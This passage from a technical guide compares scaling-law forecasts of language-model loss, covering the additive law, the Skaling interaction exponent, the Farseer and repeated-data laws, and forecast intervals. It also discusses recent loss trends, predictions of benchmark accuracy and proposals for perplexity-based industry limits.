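| 190 million | 235 | 72 | 0.49 | 0.054 | 0.057 |

Adding the 60-million-parameter models to the fit removed nearly all of the extra error on held-out runs. The held-out error then stayed near 5%, even as the extrapolation to the largest model shrank from a factor of 10 to about 3. The error on the fitted runs is about as large, so most of the remaining error comes from the formula fitting the data poorly rather than from extrapolation.

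Very short runs probably contribute to the mismatch. The smallest fresh datasets held 30 million tokens and each batch held 2.1 million, so a single pass took only 14 steps, which is probably too few for the power law to apply. The fit to all the data is consistent with this explanation, since its 15 worst outliers were all small-scale runs of the 14- and 30-million-parameter models.

### The tests side by side

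Distances in the table are multiples of the largest value in the fit.

| Study | Form | Fitted | Held out | Distance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zholus and colleagues | Three laws in C, one in N and D | 22 million to 2 billion parameters | 4 and 8 billion | 4× in N | 0.3–0.9% on real robots, 0.7–3% in simulation |
| *Predict before you train* | Chinchilla | Up to 3×10^18 FLOPs | Five models, up to 3.4×10^20 FLOPs | 113× in C, 3× in D | Mean 0.26%, largest 0.66% |
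| Gadre and colleagues | Chinchilla with equal exponents | Five runs, 11 to 411 million parameters | 1.4 and 6.9 billion | 280× and 370× in C | 0.7% each |
| Su and colleagues | Kaplan's law in N and S | 1 to 60 million parameters | 2 and 33 billion | Up to 550× in N | Curves align after warm-up |
| Besnier and colleagues | Floor plus a power of C | 1.6 million to 1.1 billion parameters | 9 billion | 8× in N | 3.6%, or about 4% at equal length |
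| *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* | Chinchilla with repeated data | 14 and 30 million parameters | 60 to 600 million | 20× in N | About 8% (RMSE of log loss) |

The errors in the last column can't be used to rank the studies, because some are averages over many checkpoints, others are errors on single runs, and the held-out losses vary much more in some studies than in others. Only three of the six studies concern next-token loss on text. Among these, Gadre and colleagues predicted two carefully tuned runs, while the repeated-data study covered everything in a very broad grid. The Chinchilla form's 2.2% error on the Farseer runs with the most compute lies between the two and is probably a better guide to ordinary cases.

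### Later checkpoints and larger models

Predictions have generally been more accurate for the rest of a run than for a new, larger model. At a fixed model size, Tissue and colleagues predicted runs three times as long as the ones they fitted, with average errors of 0.15% to 0.32%. In the large collection of published models that Choshen and colleagues analysed, an error of 4% on a larger model counted as good.

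Extrapolating from a run's own early losses can be more accurate than extrapolating from smaller models, mainly because the early losses already reflect the run's peculiarities. Suppose a poor learning rate raises a large model's loss by 2% throughout training. A law fitted to smaller, better-tuned models will predict a loss about 2% too low, but a curve fitted to the first half of the large model's run will include the extra 2%. For the driving-video model, the forecast from smaller models was about 4% too low. The curve that Besnier and colleagues fitted to the model's own losses agrees with the final measurement, because the fit could adjust the curve's floor to match. Since that agreement comes from fitting, it doesn't show how well an early part of the run would have predicted the rest.

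The advantage disappears if something changes late in the run, such as a learning-rate decay. In Topollai and Choromanska's warm-up experiments, the run with the lower loss early on often finished with the higher loss.

Nor can a test on later checkpoints reveal that the recipe stops working at a larger size.

### What the accurate forecasts had in common

Careful tuning is the most obvious feature these studies share. For each combination of model size and budget, *Predict before you train* tried three learning rates, with up to three seeds per configuration, and kept the best run. Gadre and colleagues tuned their small models in a 435-configuration search and ran smaller searches for the 1.4- and 6.9-billion-parameter models. Tuning the target model matters as much as tuning the fitted runs, because the law describes models that are about equally well tuned. But separate tuning at each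 size isn't always necessary. Zholus and colleagues used one peak learning rate for every size and still got errors below 1% from their best formula.

The accurate forecasts also came from studies that kept most of the recipe fixed. In the particle-physics study, the ratio of width to depth stayed near 100 at every size. In the robot study, a law fitted to the old recipe could not have predicted how the new one would perform. Zholus and colleagues changed only the final cooldown, training the models to predict ten steps ahead instead of two and adding higher-resolution images. Each step then took several times as much compute, so the new recipe did worse at small budgets. Beyond roughly 10^21 FLOPs it did better, and its fitted floor was lower.

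Accurate forecasts don't always require a fixed training recipe, because the particle-physics forecast stayed accurate when the batch size increased 32-fold. The driving-video forecast was inaccurate, possibly because the learning rate changed.

Fitting to runs with varied ratios of data to parameters helped when the target run's ratio was not among them. The particle-physics grid varied both data and parameters at ten compute budgets, and Gadre and colleagues' single run at 320 tokens per parameter made it possible to forecast a run at 640. But the repeated-data study had the broadest grid of all and the largest error, perhaps because its grid included runs too short to follow any power law.

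The six studies differ in too many ways to show which of these conditions matters most. Nobody has yet taken one accurate forecast and removed the conditions one at a time.

### How selective reporting could flatter the record

Researchers make many choices before a forecast appears in print, and several of them favour success.

Zholus and colleagues began with an older image encoder, the frozen network that converts camera images into features. With that encoder, the models often collapsed beyond a certain size, and more data sometimes made training unstable. They switched to a newer encoder partly because it scaled predictably. That was a sensible engineering decision, and they report it openly, but the published prediction errors describe only the system that scaled well. Someone with a new system doesn't know in advance whether it will scale predictably.

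Gadre and colleagues also chose configurations that favoured accurate predictions. They removed models between 5.2×10^16 and 5.2×10^17 FLOPs because their losses were lower than the trend, possibly because their batch sizes had given them more training steps. They then picked four configurations that followed the trend of the remaining models, after seeing that this trend predicted the 1.4- and 6.9-billion-parameter models well at 20 tokens per parameter. Success was still not guaranteed, because the main tests used different training text and one used a very different ratio of tokens to parameters.

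The main fit in the repeated-data study leaves out 15 of the 356 runs, those with the largest errors. This lowers the RMSE on single-pass runs from 0.076 to 0.043 and raises β from 0.30 to 0.44. Dropping outliers is often reasonable, but the error on the remaining runs understates the error to expect on a new run, which might itself be an outlier.

Failed forecasts may also go unpublished. If many teams made forecasts whose errors were normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 3%, and published only those with an absolute error below 1%, about a quarter of the forecasts would appear. Their average absolute error would be 0.5%, compared with 2.4% for all the forecasts.

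## Recognising when the additive form is wrong and what to fit instead

An additive law can have a small average error and still be systematically wrong. Seed noise produces random errors, so a pattern in the errors across model sizes and training lengths points to a fault in the formula or in the runs.

### Opposite signs in opposite corners

Arranging the runs in a grid, with a row for each model size and a column for each training length, can show a pattern in the errors. Each cell holds the signed relative error, which is positive when the predicted loss is too high. If the grid is complete, the predictions need no curve fitting, because the best additive prediction for a cell, by squared error, is its row's average loss plus its column's average loss minus the overall average. This allows the size and data terms to have any shape.

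An invented grid gives these errors:

| | Short runs | Medium runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | +1.4% | −0.1% | −1.5% |
| Medium model | −0.1% | 0.0% | +0.1% |
| Large model | −1.5% | +0.1% | +1.8% |

The average absolute error is 0.7% and R-squared is 0.99, so the misfit is not obvious from either number, but it is visible at the corners of the grid. Going from short to long runs lowers the small model's loss by 0.40, from 3.50 to 3.10, and the large model's by 0.58, from 3.10 to 2.52. An additive law has to predict the same improvement for both models. The fit here predicts 0.49, which is too much for the small model and too little for the large one.

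If all the errors at one model size have the same sign, that suggests poor tuning at that size. If the errors curve along one axis in the same way at every value of the other, the power term for that resource has the wrong shape. Large errors only in the shortest runs suggest that the cutoff is too early.

The corner errors also have to exceed the noise. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) trained a well-tuned 50-million-parameter model with five seeds and found a standard deviation of 0.0027 in the loss, compared with the 0.02 that Kaplan and colleagues estimated. The standard deviation was up to three times larger at higher learning rates or smaller batch sizes. The corner errors in the invented grid are about 0.05, which is above all of these noise levels.

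### Measuring the interaction

Changing the exponents can't remove this pattern, because in any law of the form L = E + f(N) + g(D), the slope in N is f′(N), which doesn't depend on D. The mixed derivative ∂²L/∂N∂D is therefore zero.

*Skaling*, which Videau and colleagues at Meta published in August 2026, tests this on real runs. It uses two grids:

- Farseer, the public collection, has 404 combinations of 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters and 1 to 512 billion tokens.
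- SK-Grid, the team's own, has 134 combinations of 134 million to 4.9 billion parameters and 316 million to 316 billion tokens.

The additive law did well in the middle of the grid, but its errors reached several percent towards the corners, with opposite signs.

The team then estimated the mixed derivative on Farseer without assuming a scaling law. For each run, they fitted a smooth local surface to the neighbouring runs, giving closer ones more weight, and read the derivatives from its coefficients. The mixed derivative was non-zero across the whole grid and mostly negative, which means that larger models generally gain more from additional data. This interaction is easy to miss in the slopes alone. They estimated that ten times the tokens makes an extra parameter about 35% more useful, and ten times the parameters makes an extra token about 17% more useful.

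### One more constant

The Skaling law adds a single exponent, k, to the additive law:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k.

Setting k to 1 gives the additive law back. Kaplan and colleagues' law in N and D has a similar outer power, but ties it to the exponents inside. With u for the sum in brackets, the mixed derivative is

∂²L/∂N∂D = k(k − 1) × u^(k−2) × αA/N^(α+1) × βB/D^(β+1).

Every factor except k − 1 is positive, so the result is negative whenever k lies between 0 and 1. The invented grid came from this formula with k = 0.4. Longer training lowers u by 3 for both models, from 8 to 5 for the small one and from 5 to 2 for the large one. But u^0.4 falls by 0.39 for the small model and 0.58 for the large one.

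Videau and colleagues fitted both laws with the same optimizer and objective. They held out random points inside each grid, the largest models, the longest runs, and a few runs far outside the grid in both directions. The table gives the relative MAE for each held-out set. The L-shaped grids contain only runs that use little compute.

| Runs fitted | Law | Inside the grid | Larger models | More tokens | Far outside |
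|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer, full grid | Additive | 0.77% | 1.48% | 1.98% | 2.46% |
| | Skaling | 0.41% | 0.47% | 0.88% | 2.31% |
| SK-Grid, full grid | Additive | 0.81% | 0.83% | 1.44% | 5.17% |
| | Skaling | 0.33% | 0.39% | 0.58% | 0.70% |
| Farseer, L-shaped | Additive | 2.51% | 4.32% | 3.29% | 9.82% |
| | Skaling | 0.85% | 0.89% | 1.35% | 1.51% |
| SK-Grid, L-shaped | Additive | 2.19% | 6.09% | 3.63% | 14.63% |
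| | Skaling | 0.33% | 0.77% | 0.55% | 1.15% |

On the full grids, the extra constant cuts the error by about half or more in every column but one. The fitted k was between 0.31 and 0.45 in all four cases, well below 1.

The results far outside the grid are harder to interpret. On SK-Grid the error falls from 5.17% to 0.70%, but only three runs are that far out. On Farseer, with seven such runs, it falls from 2.46% to 2.31%, which is less than the variation between repeated fits. Oddly, the Skaling law predicted those seven runs better when fitted to the L-shaped grid than to the full one.

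An appendix to *Skaling* suggests that much of the additive law's error on these runs comes from a badly estimated loss floor. The team refitted both laws to differences in loss between pairs of runs, which cancels the floor, and then estimated the floor separately. On Farseer, the additive law's error far outside the fitted range fell to 0.79%, lower than the Skaling law's 1.55% with the same method. On SK-Grid, the additive law's error fell only to 3.67%. The missing interaction therefore convincingly explains the additive law's errors far outside the fitted range on SK-Grid, but not on Farseer.

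The Skaling law's fitted floor is even less meaningful than the additive law's. With k below 1, the reducible part shrinks more slowly and can account for some of the loss that the additive law assigns to the floor. Switching from the additive law to the Skaling law lowered the fitted floor from 0.45 to 0.03 on the full Farseer grid and from 1.75 to 1.14 on SK-Grid. The team doesn't take the near-zero value literally, because none of its runs is large enough to show where the loss levels off.

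### Forecasting from the cheap edges

An L-shaped grid trains the smallest models for every length and the larger models only briefly. This design cut the compute for the fitted runs to a tenth on Farseer and about a fifth on SK-Grid.

The additive law works badly with this design. In the invented grid, an additive law fitted only to the other three corners predicts a loss of 3.10 + 3.10 − 3.50 = 2.70 for the large model's long run. The true loss is 2.52, so the prediction is 7% too high. Those three corners show the effect of extra parameters only in short runs, where they help least.

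The Skaling law still works because the edges also contain information about k. Along the edge of short runs, for example, the loss follows E + (A/N^α + constant)^k, and k affects how this curve bends. But this infers the interaction from the formula instead of measuring it in large models. If the formula is wrong, the error may not show up in the edge runs, so it is worth training at least one large model for a long time and keeping it out of the fit as a check.

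The test by Videau and colleagues described earlier was closer to ordinary forecasting, because it held out the Farseer runs that used the most compute at each ratio of tokens to parameters. The average error was 2.34% for the additive law, 0.60% for the Skaling law, and 0.99% for separate power laws in compute, one for each ratio. Between 10 and 40 tokens per parameter, where most people would want a forecast, the additive law did worst, at 3.47%. The separate power laws were slightly better than the Skaling law in that range, at 0.77% against 0.88%.

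### A second team finds the same interaction

Ajroldi and colleagues trained models with 48 million to 1.7 billion parameters on up to 300 billion tokens for OpenEuroLLM, a European project to build open language models. They tried a grid of learning rates and batch sizes and kept the lowest loss for each combination of N and D. They fitted both laws to the models below 1 billion parameters and used them to predict the loss of the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

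The additive law's RMSE on that model was 0.0174, compared with 0.0056 for the Skaling law. The additive law's error is small in absolute terms, but it is over six times the measured seed variation, and the held-out model has only 1.7 times the parameters of the largest fitted one. The errors also had the expected pattern, with the gain from more data growing with model size. The fitted k was 0.41, within the range that *Skaling* reports for different data and a different training recipe.

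The Skaling law's extra constant did not make the others harder to estimate. The standard error of the floor fell from 0.25 under the additive law to 0.09 under the Skaling law. For B, the additive law gave an estimate of 529 with a standard error of about 1,300, or roughly 2.5 times the estimate. The Skaling law gave 4,630 with a standard error of 2,900, or roughly 0.6 times the estimate.

Some of the apparent interaction may still come from the training recipe. Ajroldi and colleagues found that lowering the learning rate at the end of training helped more in larger models and longer runs. Applying the same cooldown correction to every loss from a constant-learning-rate run would therefore leave errors that vary with model size and run length. *Skaling* warns that poor tuning can also strengthen or weaken the interaction.

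### The wrong sign for a compute term

These measurements are evidence against the law with a separate compute term, G/C^γ. At a fixed batch size, a positive G makes the mixed derivative positive, which means extra parameters help less in longer runs. The measured derivative is mostly negative, so adding the term moves the law further from the data than having no interaction.

Allowing G to be negative fixes the sign, but the law then predicts that adding parameters to a large enough model makes the loss worse. An appendix to *Skaling* works this out for the more general term G/(N^μ D^ν). With a negative G, the term lowers the predicted loss by an amount that shrinks as N grows, which counteracts the improvement from A/N^α. The measured derivatives imply that μ is about 0.1, much smaller than α, so this effect fades more slowly than the improvement and eventually exceeds it.

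Whether this matters depends on the constants. Suppose that at 100 million parameters the size term contributes 0.80 with an exponent of 0.35, and the interaction term contributes −0.50 with an exponent of 0.1. The slopes cancel when

N = 10^8 × [(0.35 × 0.80)/(0.1 × 0.50)]^(1/0.25) ≈ 10^11.

A fit to models of up to a billion parameters would look sensible, but its predicted loss would start rising at about 100 billion parameters, or sooner with fewer training tokens. Ajroldi and colleagues considered the same kind of term and rejected it for the same reason. The Skaling law avoids the problem because its loss always falls as N or D grows. At a fixed batch size, S can replace D in it with no other change, so it is a better replacement for the compute-term law than a negative G. It also has one fewer constant.

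### A separate data curve for every model size

The Farseer runs come from an earlier attempt to model the interaction. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained about 1,000 language models and looked at how much the loss fell whenever the data grew by a factor of √2. Anything that depends only on N cancels in this difference, so under an additive law it would be the same for every model size. It wasn't. At each size, though, the difference followed a power law in D closely. Their law therefore gives every model size its own floor, coefficient and exponent:

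L = F(N) + G(N)/D^h(N).

F, G and h each have the form exp(aN^p + q), so the law has nine constants. In the team's own test on runs outside the grid, its average error was 0.50%, compared with 2.68% for the additive law. For a model with 25.1 billion parameters, about four times the largest in the grid, the nine-constant law's average error was 0.47%.

The law did much worse when Videau and colleagues refitted it to the full Farseer grid. Its errors were 1.7% inside the grid, 2.4% on larger models and 4.1% on longer runs, all higher than the additive law's. The formula is flexible, so its errors inside the grid probably come from badly fitted constants, but the researchers tried several optimizers and the original step-by-step procedure without finding a substantially better fit. However, *Practical Scaling Laws* refitted it to 200 bootstrap samples, with 50 random starts for each, and got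 a median error of 0.7% on the highest-compute Farseer runs, compared with 2.2% for the additive law. The formula seems to be good but hard to fit, which is a serious drawback for anyone with fewer runs.

Results on code also favour the Farseer law. *Scaling Laws for Code* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) fitted both laws to 117 models trained on source code. The errors on those runs were close, at 0.82% for the Farseer law and 1.03% for the additive one. On three larger runs, the Farseer law missed by 0.9%, 0.1% and 1.0%, while the additive law overpredicted the loss by 3.5%, 3.4% and 1.7%. The additive law's largest miss, 3.5% of the total loss, was about 24% of the reducible loss, which is the total minus the law's fitted floor.

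The choice of formula also changes the advice on how to spend compute. The Skaling and additive laws have the same formula for the best N, because u^k is lowest where u is lowest, but their fitted constants differ. On the Farseer data, the best number of tokens per parameter stays nearly constant as compute grows under the additive law and falls under the Skaling law, while Li and colleagues concluded from their own law that it rises. On SK-Grid, the Skaling law's ratio rises. When the laws are fitted to the Farseer data, the best ratio at 2×10^25 FLOPs is about 380 tokens per parameter under the additive law and between 20 and 40 under the Skaling law. Extrapolations from Farseer to that budget deserve little confidence, because it is nearly 5,000 times the largest run in the grid.

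### Curves that change slope

An additive law can also fail along a single axis. A floor plus a power term always falls, at a slowing rate, so it can't describe a loss that drops suddenly after a long plateau or one that rises before falling again. Researchers have seen the second pattern, called double descent, as models grow.

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, join several power laws smoothly. With one break, the law for a resource x is

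L = E + B/x^p × [1 + (x/d)^(1/f)]^(−qf).

When x is well below d, the bracket is close to 1, so the exponent is p. When x is well above d, the bracket is close to (x/d)^(−q), so the exponent becomes p + q. The constant f sets how gradual the change is. Each further break adds three more constants.

This form had the lowest extrapolation error on 15 of 20 language tasks. It added little on five ordinary language-model loss curves, where a floor plus one power term already predicted the loss to within 0.2% and including the break made one of the five predictions worse. It helped more with translation models, reducing errors from 1%–6% to 0.1%–1.7%.

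The form also cannot predict a break from data that stop well short of it. When Caballero and colleagues trained models to add four-digit numbers, the slope changed at about 415 training examples, and they could extrapolate accurately only when the fit included points at 720 examples or more.

The 2026 law of Caballero and colleagues allows for breaks in several resources at once. On Hoffmann and colleagues' runs, its extrapolation error was 0.4%, and the additive law's was 1.7%. On transformers trained at a constant learning rate, the errors were 0.8% and 7.2%. An error as large as 7.2% may mean that the additive fit included part of the early transient, which a later cutoff would remove without adding constants. The broken law's many constants are also a risk. In the robot study by Zholus and colleagues, a 19-constant version predicted one dataset worse than a floor plus one power of compute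 did. Like the single-resource form, the law can extrapolate past a break only if the fitted points come close enough to that break.

### Repeated data

The additive law in N and D can't distinguish one pass over 4 billion tokens from four passes over 1 billion. *Practical Scaling Laws*, from May 2026, separates the number of tokens processed, D, from the number of different tokens available, U. (The paper writes T for D, and D for U.) Its law is

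L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h), with h = A/N^α + B/D^β + G × N^γ/U^δ.

The three parts of h represent a model that is too small, training that is too short, and overfitting. The overfitting term grows with model size and shrinks as the amount of unique text, U, increases, so for a fixed U the best achievable loss gets worse beyond some model size. L₀ is the loss from guessing every token with equal probability, which is 10.8 for a vocabulary of 50,257. As h grows, the predicted loss approaches L₀ instead of rising without limit. When h is small and overfitting is negligible, the law is approximately additive.

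Bryant and Liu, who proposed it, compared eight-constant fits of this law with other forms on nine collections of runs. They held out either the runs with the most compute or those with the most data, and their law had the lowest error in 16 of the 18 tests. The table shows the RMSE of the log loss on the runs with the most compute in four collections:

| Runs | Additive | Muennighoff's repeated-data law | Farseer law | *Practical Scaling Laws* |
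|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.023 | 0.019 | 0.015 | 0.008 |
| Farseer | 0.022 | 0.017 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues, repeated text | 0.093 | 0.083 | 0.098 | 0.060 |
| TinyStories, repeated children's stories | 0.167 | 0.079 | 0.127 | 0.183 |

The law may succeed on Hoffmann and colleagues' runs and on Farseer because of the sign of its mixed derivative. The function h/(1 + h) flattens as h grows, just as u^k does when k is below 1, so it makes the same negative contribution to the mixed derivative, and so does the overfitting term. Handling repetition can't explain the success, since those runs repeat almost no text. The comparison doesn't include the Skaling law, which might have done equally well on these runs with two fewer constants.

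The law's results are less consistent on repeated text. It clearly beat the others on Muennighoff and colleagues' runs, but it did worse than even the additive law on TinyStories, where its error was about 18%. Anyone planning many passes over a small dataset should test both repeated-data laws on held-out runs.

### When to stay additive

The additive law has five constants, so fitting it takes fewer runs than fitting a law with six, eight or nine. Its power terms are also easy to interpret, because doubling N lowers the predicted loss by the same amount at every D. Under the Skaling law, that reduction has to be reported with a token count because it varies with D.

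The additive form is often accurate enough inside the fitted grid. Its errors of about 0.8% on both grids in *Skaling* would be adequate for interpolating between trained runs. Where the interaction is weak, the extra constant may not improve predictions outside the grid either. On Hoffmann and colleagues' runs, the fitted k was 0.77, and the Skaling law predicted the largest models slightly worse than the additive law, with errors of 1.28% and 1.16% respectively. Caballero and colleagues argue that losses become additive close enough to the floor, but the runs in *Skaling* are too far from it to settle this.

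The case for the additive law is weaker for a larger model trained for longer, because the law's errors grow in that range. Trying the Skaling law takes no extra training and adds only one constant, k. A bootstrap interval for k that includes 1 gives no reason to leave the additive law. An interval clearly below 1 is evidence of an interaction, but it doesn't guarantee better forecasts, as Hoffmann and colleagues' runs show. The choice should therefore rest on the error for held-out runs that are both larger and longer than the fitted ones.

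## Turning the fit into a forecast and reporting it

A fitted law gives one predicted loss for a planned run. Before anyone relies on that prediction, the report should give a range around it and describe the run it applies to.

### From refits to an interval

1. Resample whole runs with replacement and refit the law, about 1,000 times.
2. Predict the target's loss with each complete set of constants.
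3. Add a random error to each prediction, as large as the variation between seeds at the target's size, because the target will be a single run with its own seed.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 90% of the results.
5. Repeat for every formula and cutoff that predicted the held-out runs about equally well.

Here are some invented results for a model of 1 billion parameters, assuming that seeds change the loss with a standard deviation of 0.010:

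| Law and cutoff | Prediction | Standard deviation of refits | 90% interval with seed noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, step 2,000 | 2.400 | 0.012 | 2.374 to 2.426 |
| Additive, step 4,000 | 2.392 | 0.015 | 2.362 to 2.422 |
| Skaling, step 2,000 | 2.350 | 0.014 | 2.322 to 2.378 |
| Skaling, step 4,000 | 2.344 | 0.018 | 2.310 to 2.378 |

Moving the cutoff changes the prediction by less than 0.01. Changing the formula moves it by about 0.05, roughly twice the margin of error in the first row, and resampling under one formula would not reveal this. The full range, 2.31 to 2.43, is safer to publish. It has no exact probability because the two formulas aren't a random sample of all possible formulas, and both could be wrong in the same direction.

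Past errors help check the width of the forecast interval. If the law missed larger held-out models by 3% at a similar extrapolation distance, an interval of ±1% is too narrow. One can also count how many held-out models fall inside their own 90% intervals, but with only a handful of models, this can expose only badly overconfident intervals. Five independent models would all fall inside their intervals 59% of the time if the intervals were correct, and 3% of the time if they covered only half of all outcomes.

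### Why distance matters through its logarithm

Suppose the reducible loss is known to be R₀ at compute C₀. The law predicts

R(C) = R₀ × (C/C₀)^−α.

If the fitted exponent is too high by δ, the prediction is off by a factor of (C/C₀)^−δ. For small errors, the relative error is about δ × ln(C/C₀), so each further factor of ten in compute adds the same amount, 2.3δ. An exponent error of 0.02 gives:

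| Distance, C/C₀ | Exponent 0.02 too high | Exponent 0.02 too low |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5% too low | 4.7% too high |
| 100 | 8.8% too low | 9.6% too high |
| 1,000 | 12.9% too low | 14.8% too high |

The error in predicted reducible loss is therefore about 5% at 10 times the resource and about 10% at 100 times. With a floor of 1.80 and a reducible loss of 0.60, a 10% error is 0.06 nats, or 2.5% of the total loss.

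C₀ is best set where the runs determine the loss most precisely, usually near the middle of the fitted range on a log scale. For runs from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOPs, the middle is 10^19, so a target of 10^21 is 100 times the middle but 10 times the largest run.

This calculation holds the floor fixed. Estimating the floor as well changes the effect of the exponent, as the three-loss curve fitted by hand earlier shows. With the floor fixed at 2.00 and the loss at step 16,000 taken as known, raising the exponent from 0.4 to 0.6 lowers the forecast for step 64,000 from 2.045 to 2.034. When the floor is refitted for each exponent, the same change raises the forecast from 2.026 to 2.051, a shift more than twice as large and in the opposite direction. Step 2 therefore uses complete sets of constants rather than varying one exponent at a time.

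### What the forecast assumes

The interval covers noise and some uncertainty about the formula, but not a change of recipe. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* points out that new data or a new training protocol can change both the floor and the exponent, so a forecast should name the architecture, data mix, tokenizer, optimizer and learning-rate schedule. It should also give N and D separately.

The tokenizer is the easiest of these to overlook. If a new tokenizer encodes the same text in 10% fewer tokens, the loss per token rises by 11% even though the model predicts the text just as well. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes of text removes this effect.

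A complete forecast might read: "A dense transformer with 1 billion parameters will reach a validation loss between 2.31 and 2.43 on this text after training with AdamW for 100,000 steps on batches of 500,000 tokens from this data mix. The run will use this tokenizer and a constant learning rate with a final cooldown."

### One recipe is not the industry

A scaling law estimates how much the loss falls when a laboratory uses more compute with the same training recipe, but laboratories keep changing their recipes. Suppose a new recipe reaches every loss with a third of the compute. The compute term becomes A/(3C)^α, and with an exponent of 0.18 the reducible loss drops by 18% at the same compute. That drop is larger than any error in the table above, and no fit to the old runs could have predicted it.

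Progress can depart sharply from its trend, as it did in the loss figures that Pachocki published for OpenAI's models in November 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed these figures for METR, an independent evaluator, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, seven times as fast. Over nine months, the earlier trend would have given a drop of 0.017, but the later one gives 0.117.

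These lines plot loss against release date, so the break doesn't show that any scaling law failed. OpenAI may have used more compute, better algorithms or better data. At Anthropic, larger training runs don't seem to be the main explanation. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some at the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOPs to train. Kaplan adds that compute may still be the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. An industry forecast therefore has to account for research progress as well as the size of training runs.

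Some of the drop at OpenAI could also be due to how it was measured. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, relays concerns that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer after GPT-4, and notes that the held-out sample is small. Newer models may also train on more code, which would help them on a test made of code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, analyzed publicly downloadable models and found that using code, web text or other material made little difference. That is mildly reassuring about OpenAI's models, although Ivanov could not test them.

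### Equal losses, unequal abilities

Even a perfect forecast of pretraining loss would leave out what happens afterwards. Kaplan's figures, as 机器之心 reports them, include several models with nearly the same loss and very different scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
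| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies' losses are on different scales, so they can only be compared within a company. The loss barely changed from GPT-4o to o3, but the score rose by 22 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that rise to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Models such as o3 also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which doesn't lower their perplexity, according to overfeed.news' summary of Pachocki's post.

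Ivanov estimated how much capability improves at a fixed loss, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. A linear fit predicted each model's capability score from its release date and its base model's tokenizer-adjusted loss. At equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of that improvement didn't depend on lower loss. Nineteen models is a small sample, and Ivanov cautions that the figure may not carry over to the leading closed models.

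A loss forecast also does not indicate which abilities will appear. Pachocki associates a loss of about 0.76 with the first groundbreaking results in mathematics and expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. A scaling law can help estimate the compute needed to reach 0.70 with a given recipe, but it does not predict whether those abilities will appear.

### Predicting benchmark accuracy directly

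One response is to skip the loss and fit the benchmark scores. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, did this at Apple with 130 training experiments, on models of up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens. At a fixed 20 tokens per parameter, they fitted

−log Q = A/C^α,

where Q is accuracy. For multiple-choice tests they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. The formula has no floor because they assumed that a large enough model would get everything right, which isn't quite true of benchmarks with mislabelled questions.

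The logarithm produces the S-shaped curve that accuracy often follows. In an invented example with an exponent of 0.2 and an accuracy of 17.5% at some compute budget, successive tenfold increases in compute raise accuracy to 33%, 50%, 65% and then 76%, so the gains grow at first and then shrink.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted runs of up to 6×10^21 FLOPs and predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Over 12 benchmarks, the average error was 2.0 percentage points, or 4.7% of the measured accuracy. Errors ranged from 0.6% on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 13% on LBPP, a programming test. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the prediction was off by 5.6 percentage points.

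They also compared the direct law with the usual two-stage method, which predicts loss from compute and then accuracy from loss. In that comparison, which uses separate averages, the direct law's relative error was 2.0%, against 6.4% and 6.7% for two versions of the two-stage method. They attribute the two-stage method's larger error to compounding, because an error in the predicted loss carries into the second curve, which adds its own error.

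The right-hand side can also take the additive form A/N^α + B/D^β, which lets the ratio of tokens to parameters vary. The average relative error was 4.1% on the fitted runs and 6.4% on held-out runs that had either more compute or the highest ratio, 160 tokens per parameter.

Benchmark forecasts depend even more on the training recipe than loss forecasts do. When Krajewski and colleagues trained only on C4, a collection of web text, the models still improved predictably at general questions but performed at chance on code and mathematics. Scores near chance are too noisy to fit, so they dropped runs that scored less than 5 points above chance. This method therefore can't forecast a benchmark if every model available for the fit scores near chance on it. They report average errors rather than calibrated intervals, and their models had no later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

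### Perplexity as a limit on AI

The link between loss and ability became a policy question on November 22, 2026, when Pachocki proposed that AI developers agree on common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not cross them until they understand and can monitor their models well enough. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that developers would also agree on shared tests and check each other's safety claims. Loss is attractive for this purpose because it summarizes broad ability in one number, doesn't saturate as benchmarks do, and is available before reinforcement learning begins.

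OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea on November 30, calling perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They want developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen after a violation.

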